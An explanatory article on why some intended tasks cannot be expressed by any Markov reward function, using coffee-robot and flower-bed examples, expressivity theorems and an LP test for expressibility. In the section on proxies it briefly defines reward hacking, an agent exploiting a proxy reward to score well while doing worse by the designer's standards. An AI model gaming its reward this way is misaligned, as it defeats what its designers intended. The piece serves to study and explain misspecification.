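# Intended tasks that no reward function can express, as a source of reward misspecification

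## What does a reward function do, and when is it only a proxy?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. After each action, the agent's surroundings change and it receives a number, the reward. Over many attempts, it learns to act in ways that earn a high total reward. To get an agent to do a job, people have to express the job as a rule for assigning rewards, called the reward function. For example, researchers have rewarded a robot for each bit of forward motion to teach it to walk, and an agent in a maze may lose a point for every step it spends inside.

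Designers can write that rule badly. But even a careful designer may find no good rule if it can depend only on the agent's present situation, while success at the job depends on something else, such as what happened ten minutes ago.

### A robot that brings coffee

Suppose the people in an office want a robot to bring coffee to a desk, but only if someone asked for it earlier that morning. The example comes from *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2020), where the robot has a record of current requests and deliveries but not of earlier ones. To make the calculations easier, the version here gives the robot only its location (kitchen or desk) and what it is carrying (coffee or nothing).

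Those two facts make up the **state**, which describes the situation at a given step. There are four possible states, and in each one the robot has four **actions**: move to the other room, brew, hand over, or wait. A **policy** is a rule that says which action to take, or with what probability, in each state. A **trajectory** is the sequence of states and actions produced by following a policy. For example, the robot might start at the desk with nothing, move to the kitchen, brew, move back and hand over the cup.

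To compare trajectories, the standard method adds up the rewards along each one and shrinks the later ones. The result is the **discounted return**:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the first action, r₁ for the second and so on, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. If γ = 0.9, brewing has a reward of −0.3 (for beans, electricity and noise) and a handover has a reward of 1, then the trip to the kitchen and back has a return of 0.9 × (−0.3) + 0.9³ × 1 = −0.27 + 0.729, or about 0.46. Waiting at the desk all morning has a return of 0.

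Now suppose an office manager who remembers the requests hands out the rewards and gives the point only for coffee that somebody asked for. Whether anybody asks is a matter of chance, so the robot's return is too. The robot therefore maximises the **expected value** of its return, which is the average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability. This average depends on how often people ask.

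| Policy | Expected return if someone asks on half of mornings | Expected return if someone asks on a quarter of mornings |
|---|---|---|
| Always fetch coffee | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| Never fetch coffee | 0 | 0 |
| Fetch coffee only when asked | 0.23 | 0.11 |

The third row is the behavior the office wants, and it has the highest return in both columns, but the robot cannot carry it out. Whether or not someone has requested coffee, the robot stands at the desk with nothing in its grip. The state is the same, so a policy that depends only on the state must act the same way. Of the first two rows, fetching has the higher return if people ask on more than about 37% of mornings, and otherwise staying put does. Gaon and Brafman write more generally that, depending on how often people request coffee and the cost of making it, an agent that overlooks the problem may learn to make it always or never,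 whatever the users ask for.

That calculation relied on the manager remembering whether somebody had asked for coffee. Suppose instead that there is no manager, and the designer writes a reward function over the same four states, with any reward x for handing over a cup at the desk. If x is above 0.37, the best policy is to fetch coffee every morning; if it is below, the best policy is never to fetch it; at the exact break-even point the two tie. Changing the rewards for moving, brewing or waiting does not help either, because a given trajectory contains the same states and actions whether or not somebody asked, and so earns the same return.

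Neither the reward nor the policy of the robot in this example can take account of the request. But a reward function can be inadequate even when the agent has all the information it needs. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that for some tasks, an agent could follow every acceptable policy by looking only at the current state, yet no reward function over that state singles out those policies.

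### Why rewards usually depend on the present

A **Markov reward** depends only on the current state and action, or on the current transition (state, action and next state). A **history-based reward** may depend on everything the agent has observed and done so far. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) draws this distinction and gives the example of an office robot that has to complete several sub-tasks in a fixed order and receives 1, 2 and 10 points as it reaches them. The points for the second sub-task depend on whether the robot has already done the first, so if the state contains only its location, no Markov reward can assign them correctly.

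The standard model of the field, the Markov decision process, consists of states, actions, probabilities for the next state, a Markov reward and a discount γ. The attraction of the Markov restriction is largely practical. It makes *dynamic programming* possible, a method which works out the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. The value V(s) of a state is the highest expected return the agent can get from there, and it obeys an equation named after Richard Bellman:

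V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The value of a state is the highest total any action can give, counting the immediate reward R plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible next states s′. With x = 1, we can calculate the coffee robot's values by working backward from the end. Being at the desk with coffee has a value of 1. Being in the kitchen with coffee is one step earlier, so its value is 0.9. In the kitchen with nothing, the robot gets a reward of −0.3 for brewing, so the value is −0.3 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.51. At the desk with nothing, the value is 0.9 × 0.51, or about 0.46, the same as before. Under the manager's history-based reward, the first step of this calculation fails because being at the desk with coffee would be worth 1 on some mornings and 0 on others, which leaves no single value to use for the earlier states.

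Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, describe what researchers gain by accepting the model. Every Markov decision process has at least one optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state, and dynamic programming can find it. Simple learning algorithms rely on the same structure. Q-learning, for example, stores one number for each pair of state and action. After every step, it moves the number for the pair just visited a little towards the reward received plus the discounted highest number available in the next state. The coffee robot needs sixteen such numbers, but a table over histories would need one for every possible history. There are 16¹⁰ conceivable sequences of ten state–action pairs, about a trillion. The layout of the office rules most of them out, but the count still grows exponentially with length.

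Abel, Dabney and colleagues give this growth as one of three reasons for concentrating on Markov rewards. The others are that economists, psychologists and biologists also tend to treat reward as the immediate worth of a state of affairs, such as the price of a solar panel, and that Markov rewards are standard in the field. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) treats standard algorithms as unusable with non-Markov rewards until added memory makes the reward Markov again.

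None of these reasons has much to do with what people want. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) makes the point that the subject has historically focused far more on what rewards make easy to compute than on which goals they can capture. A state may also be good enough for one purpose but not for another. For example, the coffee robot's position and load perfectly predict its next position and load, but they cannot distinguish a welcome cup from an unwelcome one.

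### The reward hypothesis

The practice rests on a claim about goals in general, usually called the reward hypothesis. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, trace it to Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, who stated it in 2004. According to Sutton, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be understood as maximising the expected value of the "cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", where a scalar is a single number. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) credit the hypothesis to Sutton and Michael Littman together in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, a post on DeepMind's website with the same title as the research paper.

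Sutton's reward hypothesis requires a single number at each step and a sum of those numbers, but it does not require the reward to be Markov or otherwise limit what it can depend on. Bowling and colleagues point out that it also leaves open where the reward comes from. The agent might be able to compute it from its own observations, or an outside observer might supply it, as the office manager did. They also show that if a person's preferences over possible histories obey the usual axioms of rational choice, then some utility function ranks those histories, and a reward equal to the change in utility at each step adds up to the right total. Computing this reward generally requires a complete memory of the past. The hypothesis is therefore fairly easy to satisfy when the reward can depend on the whole history, and the dispute is over the stricter claim that a reward that depends only on the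 current transition is enough.

In the 2024 paper, Abel and colleagues say that the hypothesis was meant to organise thinking about goals, and that researchers have since come to treat it as an assumption. That seems true of much applied work, where designers start by asking which reward to use and rarely ask whether a suitable one exists.

### Misspecification and proxies

A reward function can define the task, and it can guide the agent so that it learns the task faster. Abel, Dabney and colleagues take this distinction from earlier work by Sorg and focus on the first job. They picture a designer, Alice, and a learning agent, Bob. Alice has a task in mind and then, as a separate step, writes a reward function to convey it to Bob. Her idea of the task may draw on far more knowledge than Bob can perceive or represent.

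Errors can enter at that second step. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, **reward misspecification** occurs whenever the reward used in training fails to preserve the preference ordering of the true objective. Multiplying all of the coffee robot's rewards by ten makes them ten times too large but leaves every comparison between policies the same, so the reward is not misspecified. The survey also defines a "proxy gap", the true reward minus the one in use. By this reasoning, a large gap can be harmless, but even a small gap is harmful if it reverses the ranking of two policies.

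A **proxy** is a reward that the agent optimises in place of the intended task and that differs from the task in some cases. The agent may exploit those cases to score well while doing worse by the designer's standards, which researchers call reward hacking.

Designers usually settle for a proxy because the true reward is hard to specify. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) starts from a true reward that is too complex to write down exactly, so the agent optimises an approximation. Abel, Dabney and colleagues repeat a household example from Littman and others, in which it is hard to decide how much to penalise a scuffed wall or a dropped clean fork. In both cases a correct reward function exists, but the designer has failed to find it or finds it too hard to write out. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* places the true reward and the proxy in the same set of functions,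 so with enough effort the designer could have picked the true one.

The coffee robot is a different case. Its designer knows exactly what the office wants and could easily explain it, but no function of position and load expresses it. This suggests an argument that misspecification has a source that better design cannot remove. The designer must write the reward as a function of the available state, meaning the information the reward may depend on. No such function captures the intended task, so every reward the designer can write departs from it.

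The conclusion follows if the premises hold, but how much it matters depends on what counts as the task. If an office would settle for the better of "always" and "never", a reward function can express that with a single number on the handover. The conclusion is a problem only for an office that insists on exactly what it requested.

Whether a reward function can express a task also depends on whether the definition of the state can be changed. Gaon and Brafman fix their robot's problem by adding a variable that records whether an order is waiting to be served. In the simpler version, this turns four states into eight, and an ordinary Markov reward function over the eight can then reward the robot for the right cups. They hold that such a fix is always possible except in pathological cases, though a person or learning procedure must first find the right variable.

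Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved that such tasks exist, but their proof doesn't show how common they are. Gaon and Brafman go further and say that many real-world rewards depend on the past. Their other example is serving food only if the diner's hands were washed earlier and nothing has dirtied them since. It is easy to think of more examples, but they are weak evidence about how often a designer will face such a task without an available remedy.

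## What does it mean that no reward can express a task?

Whether a reward function can express a task depends on what counts as a task. If a task is defined as a reward function, every task is trivially expressible. Abel and colleagues avoid this by separating what Alice, the designer, wants from the reward she writes for Bob, the agent. Alice can decide what she wants in any terms she likes.

Tasks described in ordinary words are too vague for a proof. In their post on DeepMind's website, Abel and colleagues give the example "balance this pole," and there is no exact way to check a reward function against that phrase. So they study tasks that consist of judgments about behavior, such as that a policy is acceptable or that one policy is better than another.

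### Three kinds of task

Suppose a robot looks after two flower beds, starting at the left one. At each step it gives the bed it is at either feed 1 or feed 2, then drives to the other bed. The state is the bed it is at. If it always gives the same bed the same feed, it has four possible policies: 11, 12, 21 and 22. Policy 12 gives feed 1 to the left bed and feed 2 to the right bed.

The simplest way for Alice to say what she wants is to give a **set of acceptable policies**, with all others counted as unacceptable. If feed 2 could scorch the plants, her set might contain only the policy 11. Abel and colleagues consider only deterministic policies, which pick one fixed action in each state.

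Alice can say more with a **partial order on policies**. She ranks some pairs of policies, with ties allowed, and may leave other pairs unranked. Abel and colleagues motivate this with a small grid, taken from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, that has a goal in one square and a fire in another. If Alice names only the best policy, she has not said whether walking straight into the fire is worse than never leaving the start.

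A **partial order on trajectories** ranks equal-length sequences of states and actions. For example, Alice might most want Bob to reach the goal safely in under thirty steps and, failing that, to reach some halfway point in under twenty.

A reward function expresses a task if the numbers it produces agree with all of Alice's judgments. For trajectories, the number is the discounted return. For policies, it is the policy's value, which is the expected discounted return when the agent follows that policy from the start state.

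Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, prefer to define a task as a ranking of all policies. They point out that if a task is a single deterministic policy, some reward always makes that policy optimal. But in fields such as robotics, finding the best policy is usually infeasible, so the designer will probably end up with an imperfect one and needs the reward to rank imperfect policies correctly too.

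Abel and colleagues define two standards for a set of acceptable policies. The **equal standard** requires all acceptable policies to have the same value and every unacceptable policy to have a lower one. The **range standard** lets acceptable policies differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one. They treat the equal standard as the default because it is equivalent to a policy ranking with two tiers.

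The flower beds show that a task can be expressible by the range standard but not by the equal standard. Suppose Alice will accept anything except feed 2 on both beds. She gives 1 point for each use of feed 1 and nothing for feed 2, with γ = 0.9. Policy 11 earns a point at every step, so its value is 10. Policy 12 earns points only at the left bed, for a value of 5.26, and policy 21 only at the right bed, for 4.74. Policy 22 earns 0. This reward meets the range standard. The next calculation shows that no reward meets the equal standard for the same task.

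### A task that fails both standards

Now suppose Alice wants to compare the two feeds, so one bed should always get feed 1 and the other feed 2. She doesn't mind which bed gets which, so her acceptable policies are 12 and 21. Abel and colleagues use this as their central example, with abstract states and actions instead of flower beds.

Let a₁ and a₂ be the rewards for giving feed 1 and feed 2 to the left bed, and b₁ and b₂ the rewards for giving them to the right bed. Alice can choose any four numbers. A robot with policy ij earns aᵢ, then bⱼ, then aᵢ again and so on, so the value of the policy is

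V(ij) = aᵢ + γbⱼ + γ²aᵢ + γ³bⱼ + … = (aᵢ + γbⱼ) / (1 − γ²)

Adding the values of the two acceptable policies gives

V(12) + V(21) = (a₁ + a₂ + γb₁ + γb₂) / (1 − γ²)

The values of 11 and 22 add up to exactly the same thing. So for every reward and every discount,

V(12) + V(21) = V(11) + V(22)

If both acceptable policies were better than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right. That is impossible, so no reward meets the range standard. The equal standard is stricter, so no reward meets that either. Letting the reward depend on the next state doesn't help, because the robot always drives to the other bed.

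Which feed Alice wants on one bed depends on which feed the other bed gets. She wants feed 1 on the left bed if the right bed gets feed 2, and not otherwise. But a reward for using feed 1 on the left bed adds the same amount to the total whichever feed the right bed gets.

The equation also applies to the earlier case. If 11, 12 and 21 have the same value, 22 must have it too, so no reward can make the first three equally good and 22 worse. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) contains the same result for a two-state environment, where any reward that gives three of the policies equal values must give the fourth the same value.

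Partial orders on policies fail in the same way, for example when 12 and 21 are ranked equal and above the other two policies. For partial orders on trajectories, the first two steps are enough, because their return is aᵢ + γbⱼ and the same terms cancel. Together these cases prove Theorem 4.1 of Abel and colleagues, which states that for each of the three kinds of task, there is an environment and a task in it that no Markov reward expresses.

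### Does the result depend on the example?

Abel and colleagues state in their appendix that this task is inexpressible however the actions affect the state, and whatever the discount, so the cause isn't that the robot cannot choose where to go next. They don't explain why the task remains inexpressible, but it follows from an argument they use elsewhere in the appendix.

Suppose some reward expresses a set of acceptable policies. If a policy in the set is not optimal in every state, then by the policy improvement theorem, changing its action in some state raises the value there without lowering it anywhere else. The new policy is at least as good from the start state, so it must be acceptable too, because every unacceptable policy is strictly worse than every acceptable one. Repeating this step leads to an optimal policy without leaving the set. We can also move between any two optimal policies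 by changing the action in one state at a time, because any combination of optimal actions is optimal. So we can get from any acceptable policy to any other by changing the action in one state at a time, without passing through an unacceptable policy.

Alice's feed trial has no such route. Policies 12 and 21 differ at both beds, and the only policies between them are 11 and 22.

By the same argument, no reward can express a set of just two policies that differ in two or more states. So every environment where the agent has a choice in at least two states has a task that no reward can express. This is stronger than Theorem 4.1, which only covers some pairs of environment and task. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, David Abel and Mark Ho informally restate the theorem as true of any finite environment. That is slightly too strong, because in an environment with only one state, Alice can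 express any set of acceptable actions by giving 1 point for each of them and 0 for the rest.

Abel and colleagues also tried random tasks in small environments, and in nearly all settings they found some that no reward could express.

### Always moving in the same direction

Abel and colleagues give a more familiar example, in which a robot on a grid should always move in the same direction. The state is the robot's position, and the four acceptable policies are always left, always right, always up and always down. Any two of these policies differ in every square, so by the argument above no reward ranks these four above all other policies.

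How much this matters depends on where the robot starts. Suppose it always starts in the same square in the middle of a walled grid, and its moves never go wrong. The four straight paths then have only the starting square in common. Alice can give 1 point for any move from the start, 1 point for moving right in the squares directly to the right of it, 1 point for moving up in the squares directly above it, and so on. A robot that maximises this reward will walk in a straight line until it reaches the wall, and then keep pushing against it. The reward fails to express the task only because it cannot penalise policies that choose a different action in squares the robot never visits. Alice's set excludes these policies, but she could not tell them apart from the policies in it by watching the robot.

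Bowling and colleagues call this the steady-state type of counterexample. They assume that preferences between policies come from preferences between outcomes, so two policies with identical outcomes must be equally good, and the counterexample disappears. That seems right, since it is hard to see what Alice loses. They call the flower-bed kind the entailment type, because the values of some of its policies entail the values of others.

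If the robot might start in any square, no reward function can express the same-direction task. A reward that makes all four policies optimal must make every direction optimal in every square, so it makes zigzagging optimal too.

The DeepMind post by Abel and colleagues gives a version with a single starting square. A robot starts in the corner of a grid with an obstacle in the middle and should go all the way around, either clockwise or counterclockwise. Both routes pass through the same squares, so if both are optimal, it is optimal to move either way in each square. A robot that goes clockwise from one square and counterclockwise from the next will then move back and forth between the two forever, and earn as much reward as a robot that completes the loop. Adding the robot's last move to the state would solve the problem, but it would change the state over which Alice writes the reward.

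### How to test whether a task is expressible

Abel and colleagues provide a procedure that either returns a suitable reward or reports that none exists, so Alice doesn't need to find a proof like this for every task.

It relies on the fact that the value of a policy is a weighted sum of rewards. The weight for a state and action is the expected number of times that the agent takes that action in that state, counting later visits for less:

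ρ(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

V = Σ ρ(s, a) R(s, a)

These visitation frequencies depend on the policy and the environment, but not on the reward. For the flower beds with γ = 0.9, they are:

| Policy | Feed 1, left bed | Feed 2, left bed | Feed 1, right bed | Feed 2, right bed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5.26 | 0 | 0 | 4.74 |
| 21 | 0 | 5.26 | 4.74 | 0 |
| 11 | 5.26 | 0 | 4.74 | 0 |
| 22 | 0 | 5.26 | 0 | 4.74 |

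Once Alice has these numbers, the only unknowns are the rewards, and each of her judgments becomes a linear equation or inequality. To find rewards that satisfy all of them at once, she has to solve a linear program, a type of problem for which there are fast algorithms. For a set of acceptable policies under the equal standard, the procedure is:

1. Calculate the visitation frequencies of the acceptable policies and of their "fringe", which consists of the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state.
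2. Require all acceptable policies to have the same value.
3. Require every fringe policy to have a value that is lower by at least some margin ε.
4. Find the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If ε is greater than zero, return those rewards. Otherwise, report that no reward expresses the task.

Without the margin, a reward of zero everywhere would satisfy every condition, since all policies would tie.

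Checking the fringe is enough, by the same one-state-at-a-time argument. We can improve any unacceptable policy step by step until it is optimal. Along the way it must enter the acceptable set, and the last policy before it enters is in the fringe. That fringe policy is at least as good as the starting policy, so if the acceptable policies beat the fringe, they beat every unacceptable policy.

Checking only the fringe policies saves an enormous amount of work. A grid of 100 squares with four possible moves has 4¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, or about 10⁶⁰. In the same-direction task, each of the four acceptable policies has 300 neighbors (three other moves in each of 100 squares), so there are only 1,200 fringe policies to check. The appendix's bound on the size of the fringe is too small because it leaves out the number of states, but the correct number is still manageable.

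In the feed trial, the fringe consists of 11 and 22. Policy 12 has to beat 22 by at least ε, so 5.26(a₁ − a₂) ≥ ε. It also has to beat 11 by at least ε, so 4.74(b₂ − b₁) ≥ ε. But policies 12 and 21 must have the same value, so 5.26(a₁ − a₂) must be the negative of 4.74(b₂ − b₁). They cannot both be positive, so the largest possible ε is 0 and the program reports failure. If Alice accepts only policy 11 and keeps her rewards between 0 and 1, the program succeeds. One solution gives 1 point for feed 1 and 0 for feed 2 at both beds, which puts policy 11 ahead of the next-best policy by 4.74.

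*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) describes the condition for the range standard geometrically. Each row of the table is a point in a space with one dimension per column. The weighted averages of the acceptable points form one region, and those of the unacceptable points form another. Some reward puts every acceptable policy above a cutoff and every unacceptable one below it exactly when the two regions share no point. In the feed trial, the point halfway between 12 and 21 is also halfway between 11 and 22, so the regions meet.

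Theorem 4.3 states that the procedure takes polynomial time for all three kinds of task, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. That size includes Alice's description of the task, and a ranking of every policy on the 100-square grid would be too long for her to write down. The theorem also assumes that rewards can take any numerical value. If rewards can only be 0 or 1, Abel and colleagues prove that testing a partial order on policies is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method that works in every case.

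They also tested whether an agent can learn from a reward that the program returns. They used the textbook grid with the goal and the fire, and made the agent slip sideways on 35% of its moves. The acceptable set contained two very cautious policies, which choose a safe sideways move next to the fire and rely on slipping to make progress. They ran Q-learning 50 times, for 250 short episodes each. With the designed reward, the agent soon learned one of the two policies. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned a slightly different policy, because other policies are optimal under that reward. The comparison mainly confirms that the program works, because Alice had to know the right policies in advance to build the reward.

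If the program reports failure, Alice learns about her state as well as her task. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues suggest using the procedure to detect when the state contains too little information for an agent to learn the task.

### What the result assumes

Abel and colleagues assume a finite environment that includes the discount and whose states and actions are already fixed. Alice has to know the probability of each transition to calculate the visitation frequencies. The reward is Markov and deterministic, so it always gives the same number for the same transition.

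Some of these assumptions make little difference. Abel and colleagues compare policies by their value from one start state, but a designer who cares about several starts can add an artificial first state that leads to each with the right probability. A stricter designer could require the acceptable policies to be better from every state. Abel and colleagues note that many inexpressible tasks stay inexpressible under this requirement, including the feed trial.

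Restricting tasks to deterministic policies makes them easier to express. Suppose Alice wants feed 1 on the right bed and doesn't care which feed the left bed gets, as long as it never changes. Among deterministic policies, she accepts 11 and 21, and a reward for using feed 1 on the right bed is enough to express this. But if the robot can also choose the left bed's feed by coin toss on every visit, she would reject that policy. Its value is always the average of V(11) and V(21), so no reward can put it below both, as her task requires.

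Because they set aside the role of reward in guiding learning, an agent may still fail to learn a task that its reward expresses.

### One task in several environments

Alice may not know exactly which environment Bob will end up in. If she has a finite list of possible environments with the same states and actions, she can put the conditions for all of them into one linear program and look for a reward that works in all of them. But Theorem 4.7 shows that such a reward may not exist, even if the task is expressible in each environment separately.

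Abel and colleagues' proof uses two environments, each with a start state, state 1 and state 2. The agent moves from the start state to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. In the first environment, action 1 then keeps the agent where it is and action 2 moves it to the other state. In the second, these effects are reversed. The task is to take action 1 in state 1 and action 2 in state 2. In the first environment, this means going to state 1 and staying there, so a reward for being in state 1 works. In the second, it means going to state 2 and staying there, which requires the opposite reward.

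This proof covers only rewards that depend on the state alone. If the reward can also depend on the action, Alice can give a point for action 1 in state 1 and for action 2 in state 2, which works in both environments. Abel and colleagues suspected that similar cases exist for more general rewards, and we can construct one with a partial order on policies.

Suppose a robot starts in a hall and can take action A or B. In one building, A leads to the red room and B to the blue room, and in another building the rooms are swapped. Once in a room, the robot stays there and repeats A or B forever. Alice judges that always choosing A is better than choosing B in the hall and A afterwards, and that always choosing B is better than choosing A in the hall and B afterwards.

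In the building where A leads to the red room, her judgments compare A in the red room with A in the blue room, and B in the blue room with B in the red room. If we add the two inequalities, the rewards in the hall cancel out, and what remains is

R(red, A) + R(blue, B) > R(blue, A) + R(red, B)

In the other building, the rooms are swapped and the inequality is reversed. Alice can easily satisfy either inequality alone, but no reward satisfies both, even if it depends on the full transition. Abel and colleagues conclude that she has to know precisely which environment Bob will be in. With a complete list of candidate environments, she can find out whether one reward works in all of them. But if the list leaves out the building where Bob ends up, the reward she gets from it may rank his policies in the wrong order.

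## Which kinds of goals cannot be expressed, and why?

Alice's linear program tests one task in one environment, so it doesn't show what inexpressible goals have in common. Bowling and colleagues state five conditions on a person's preferences and prove that a Markov reward can match those preferences if and only if all five hold. Most inexpressible goals break one of these conditions, and the rest break an assumption about what a goal is.

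Bowling and colleagues assume that a goal consists of preferences over **histories**, which are finite sequences of observations and actions. Because chance often affects what happens, the preferences also cover lotteries, such as an even chance of one history or another. The environment determines which histories are possible but is not part of the goal.

They also assume that a policy matters only through the histories it produces. Alice prefers policy A to policy B if, from some time step onward, she always prefers the lottery over histories that A has produced so far to the one that B has produced. This definition covers both goals with a deadline and goals that go on forever.

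### The five conditions

1. Completeness. Given any two lotteries, Alice prefers one of them or is indifferent. She is never unable to compare them.
2. Transitivity. If she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then she likes A at least as much as C.
3. Independence. If she prefers an apple to a banana, she also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same coin toss between a banana and chocolate, however the coin is weighted.
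4. Continuity. If she prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate, then some lottery between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good to her as the banana.
5. Temporal γ-indifference (temporal indifference for short). If the same step comes before two histories, it multiplies the difference in their value to her by a factor between 0 and 1, which depends only on that step.

The first four are the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms of rational choice. They hold exactly when there is a utility function u whose expected value ranks the lotteries as Alice does. But u could give each history a number unrelated to any other history's, which doesn't help a designer who has to assign rewards one step at a time.

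Temporal indifference connects the numbers. If t·A is history A with step t put in front of it, the condition is

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

Now let B be the empty history, with utility 0. Then t·B is just the step t, and we can call its utility r(t). This gives

u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t) u(A)

This is the discounted return, except that the discount can vary from step to step. Conversely, any preferences that come from such a reward and discount satisfy all five conditions.

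Most software uses a constant discount, which lets rewards express fewer goals than a varying discount would. A designer who can choose only the rewards may therefore be unable to express a goal that satisfies all five conditions.

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) uses a condition that is easier to picture, called memorylessness. It requires that if Alice prefers one future to another, she still prefers it whatever happened beforehand. Bowling and colleagues show that, given the first four conditions, temporal indifference is memorylessness plus the requirement that no step makes later events count for more.

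In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues point out that writing down a Markov reward forces the goal to obey all five conditions. The table shows which conditions different kinds of goals violate.

| Kind of goal | Example | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences about states never reached | Use the right feed at a bed the robot never visits | The assumption that policies matter only through histories |
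| Dependence on earlier steps | Bring coffee only if someone asked | Temporal indifference |
| Constraints on averages | Use no more power than the robot generates, on average | Independence and continuity |
| Strict priorities | Never accept extra risk of injury to deliver more parcels | Continuity |
| Worst-case balancing | Judge the robot by the building it serves worse | Independence |
| Aversion to risk | Prefer $900,000 to an even chance of $2 million | Temporal indifference, and in some forms independence |
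| Modal tasks | Always be able to return to the start | The assumption that goals are preferences over histories |
| Incomparable values | Justice and mercy | Completeness |

None of these breaks transitivity, but a goal that combines several people's preferences might. If three people rank three plans as ABC, BCA and CAB, a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. No reward function can reproduce that cycle.

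The alternatives to Markov rewards also have limits. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of specifying an objective by the policy rankings each can express. Rewards with a finite memory, formulas in temporal logic and long-run average rewards can each express a task that the other two cannot. They argue that no method is both dominantly expressive and straightforward to optimise with current techniques.

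### States the robot never reaches

Suppose that using feed 2 on the left bed makes the flower-bed robot stay there forever, and Alice accepts only policy 21. If the robot starts at the left bed, policies 21 and 22 produce the same history. As in the same-direction task with a single starting square, she is distinguishing between policies with identical outcomes, which rules out a reward function before the five conditions are considered.

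Alice might have a reason for her preference if somebody could pick up the robot and put it down at the right bed. But then the description of the environment should include that event, even if it is unlikely. Once it does, the two policies produce different histories, and giving a point for each correct use of feed solves the problem.

### Goals that depend on earlier steps

In Alice's feed trial, the feed the robot has just used determines which of two futures she prefers. Temporal indifference rules this out, because multiplying the difference in value between the two futures by a non-negative factor cannot reverse its sign.

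The coffee robot never observes the request, so the office's preferences are not over the robot's histories. For such cases, Bowling and colleagues have a second version of their theorem, in which the preferences are over what the designer observes and the designer gives the reward. The designer's preferences also flip, because she prefers a cup to no cup if someone has asked for coffee, and no cup to a wasted one if nobody has.

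Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh justify memorylessness by arguing that a state containing everything relevant to predicting the future should also contain everything needed to compare futures. This is a reasonable design rule, but the coffee robot example shows that a state can contain enough information to predict outcomes without containing enough to judge them. Adding the missing information to the state can often make such goals expressible.

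### Constraints

Suppose Alice has a solar-powered delivery robot. She wants it to deliver as many parcels as possible on average, but on average it must not use more power than it generates. In mathematical terms, she maximises the expected value of r₁ (parcels) on the condition that the expected value of r₂ (power generated minus power used) is at least 0. The robot can spend a day in three ways:

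| Plan | Average parcels (r₁) | Average power balance (r₂) | Meets the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: short round | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| B: long round | 3 | −1 | No |
| C: sit in the sun | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Even chance of A or C | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Even chance of B or C | 1.5 | 0 | Yes |

Alice prefers A to B because B uses too much power. By independence, she should also prefer an even chance of A or C to an even chance of B or C. But both mixtures meet the power constraint, and the one with B delivers three times as many parcels, so she prefers it.

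No reward can reproduce these preferences, because if u(A) is greater than u(B), then the average of u(A) and u(C) is greater than the average of u(B) and u(C). Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constraints can break the independence axiom.

Alice's preferences also violate continuity. She ranks A above C and C above B, so continuity requires some lottery between A and B to be exactly as good as C. No such lottery exists. Even a tiny chance of B pushes the average power balance below 0, which makes the lottery worse than C, and with no chance of B she gets plan A, which is better than C.

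Alice's best policy is to toss a coin every morning, and no reward makes that policy the only optimal one. With r₁ + λr₂ as the reward, λ sets the weight on power. If λ is below 1.5, the robot does the long round every day and breaks the constraint. If λ is above 1.5, it sits in the sun every day and delivers nothing. At exactly 1.5, plans B and C are both worth 1.5, so every mixture of them is optimal, including the two that Alice doesn't want.

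Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that the goals of living things have this form. An animal has to keep its temperature, acidity and so on within limits, and they treat each limit as a criterion to meet instead of a quantity to maximise. Their example is an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk within a survival budget. That is a constraint on an average, so the argument applies. It doesn't apply to a limit on body temperature itself, because if the state includes temperature, a reward function can express the limit with a large penalty for crossing it.

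### Strict priorities and worst cases

Constraints are one way of combining several rewards into one ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate proved that if such a ranking depends only on how much of each reward a policy earns on average, and a single Markov reward reproduces it, then a weighted sum of the original rewards reproduces it too.

The proof uses the fact that a policy's value is a linear function of its visitation frequencies. Two policies with equal value under every original reward must also have equal value under the single reward. So any change in the frequencies that preserves all the original values also preserves the value under the single reward. By linearity, the value under the single reward is then a weighted sum of the original values. The economist John Harsanyi proved a similar theorem in 1955 about combining several people's preferences into one, but his theorem covers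 every lottery over a finite set of outcomes, while a policy can produce only some lotteries.

Skalse and Abate use the theorem to show that a single reward cannot express four common ways of combining rewards: constraints, strict priorities, judging a policy by its worst result, and counting how many targets it reaches. The exceptions are degenerate cases, such as a constraint that every policy meets.

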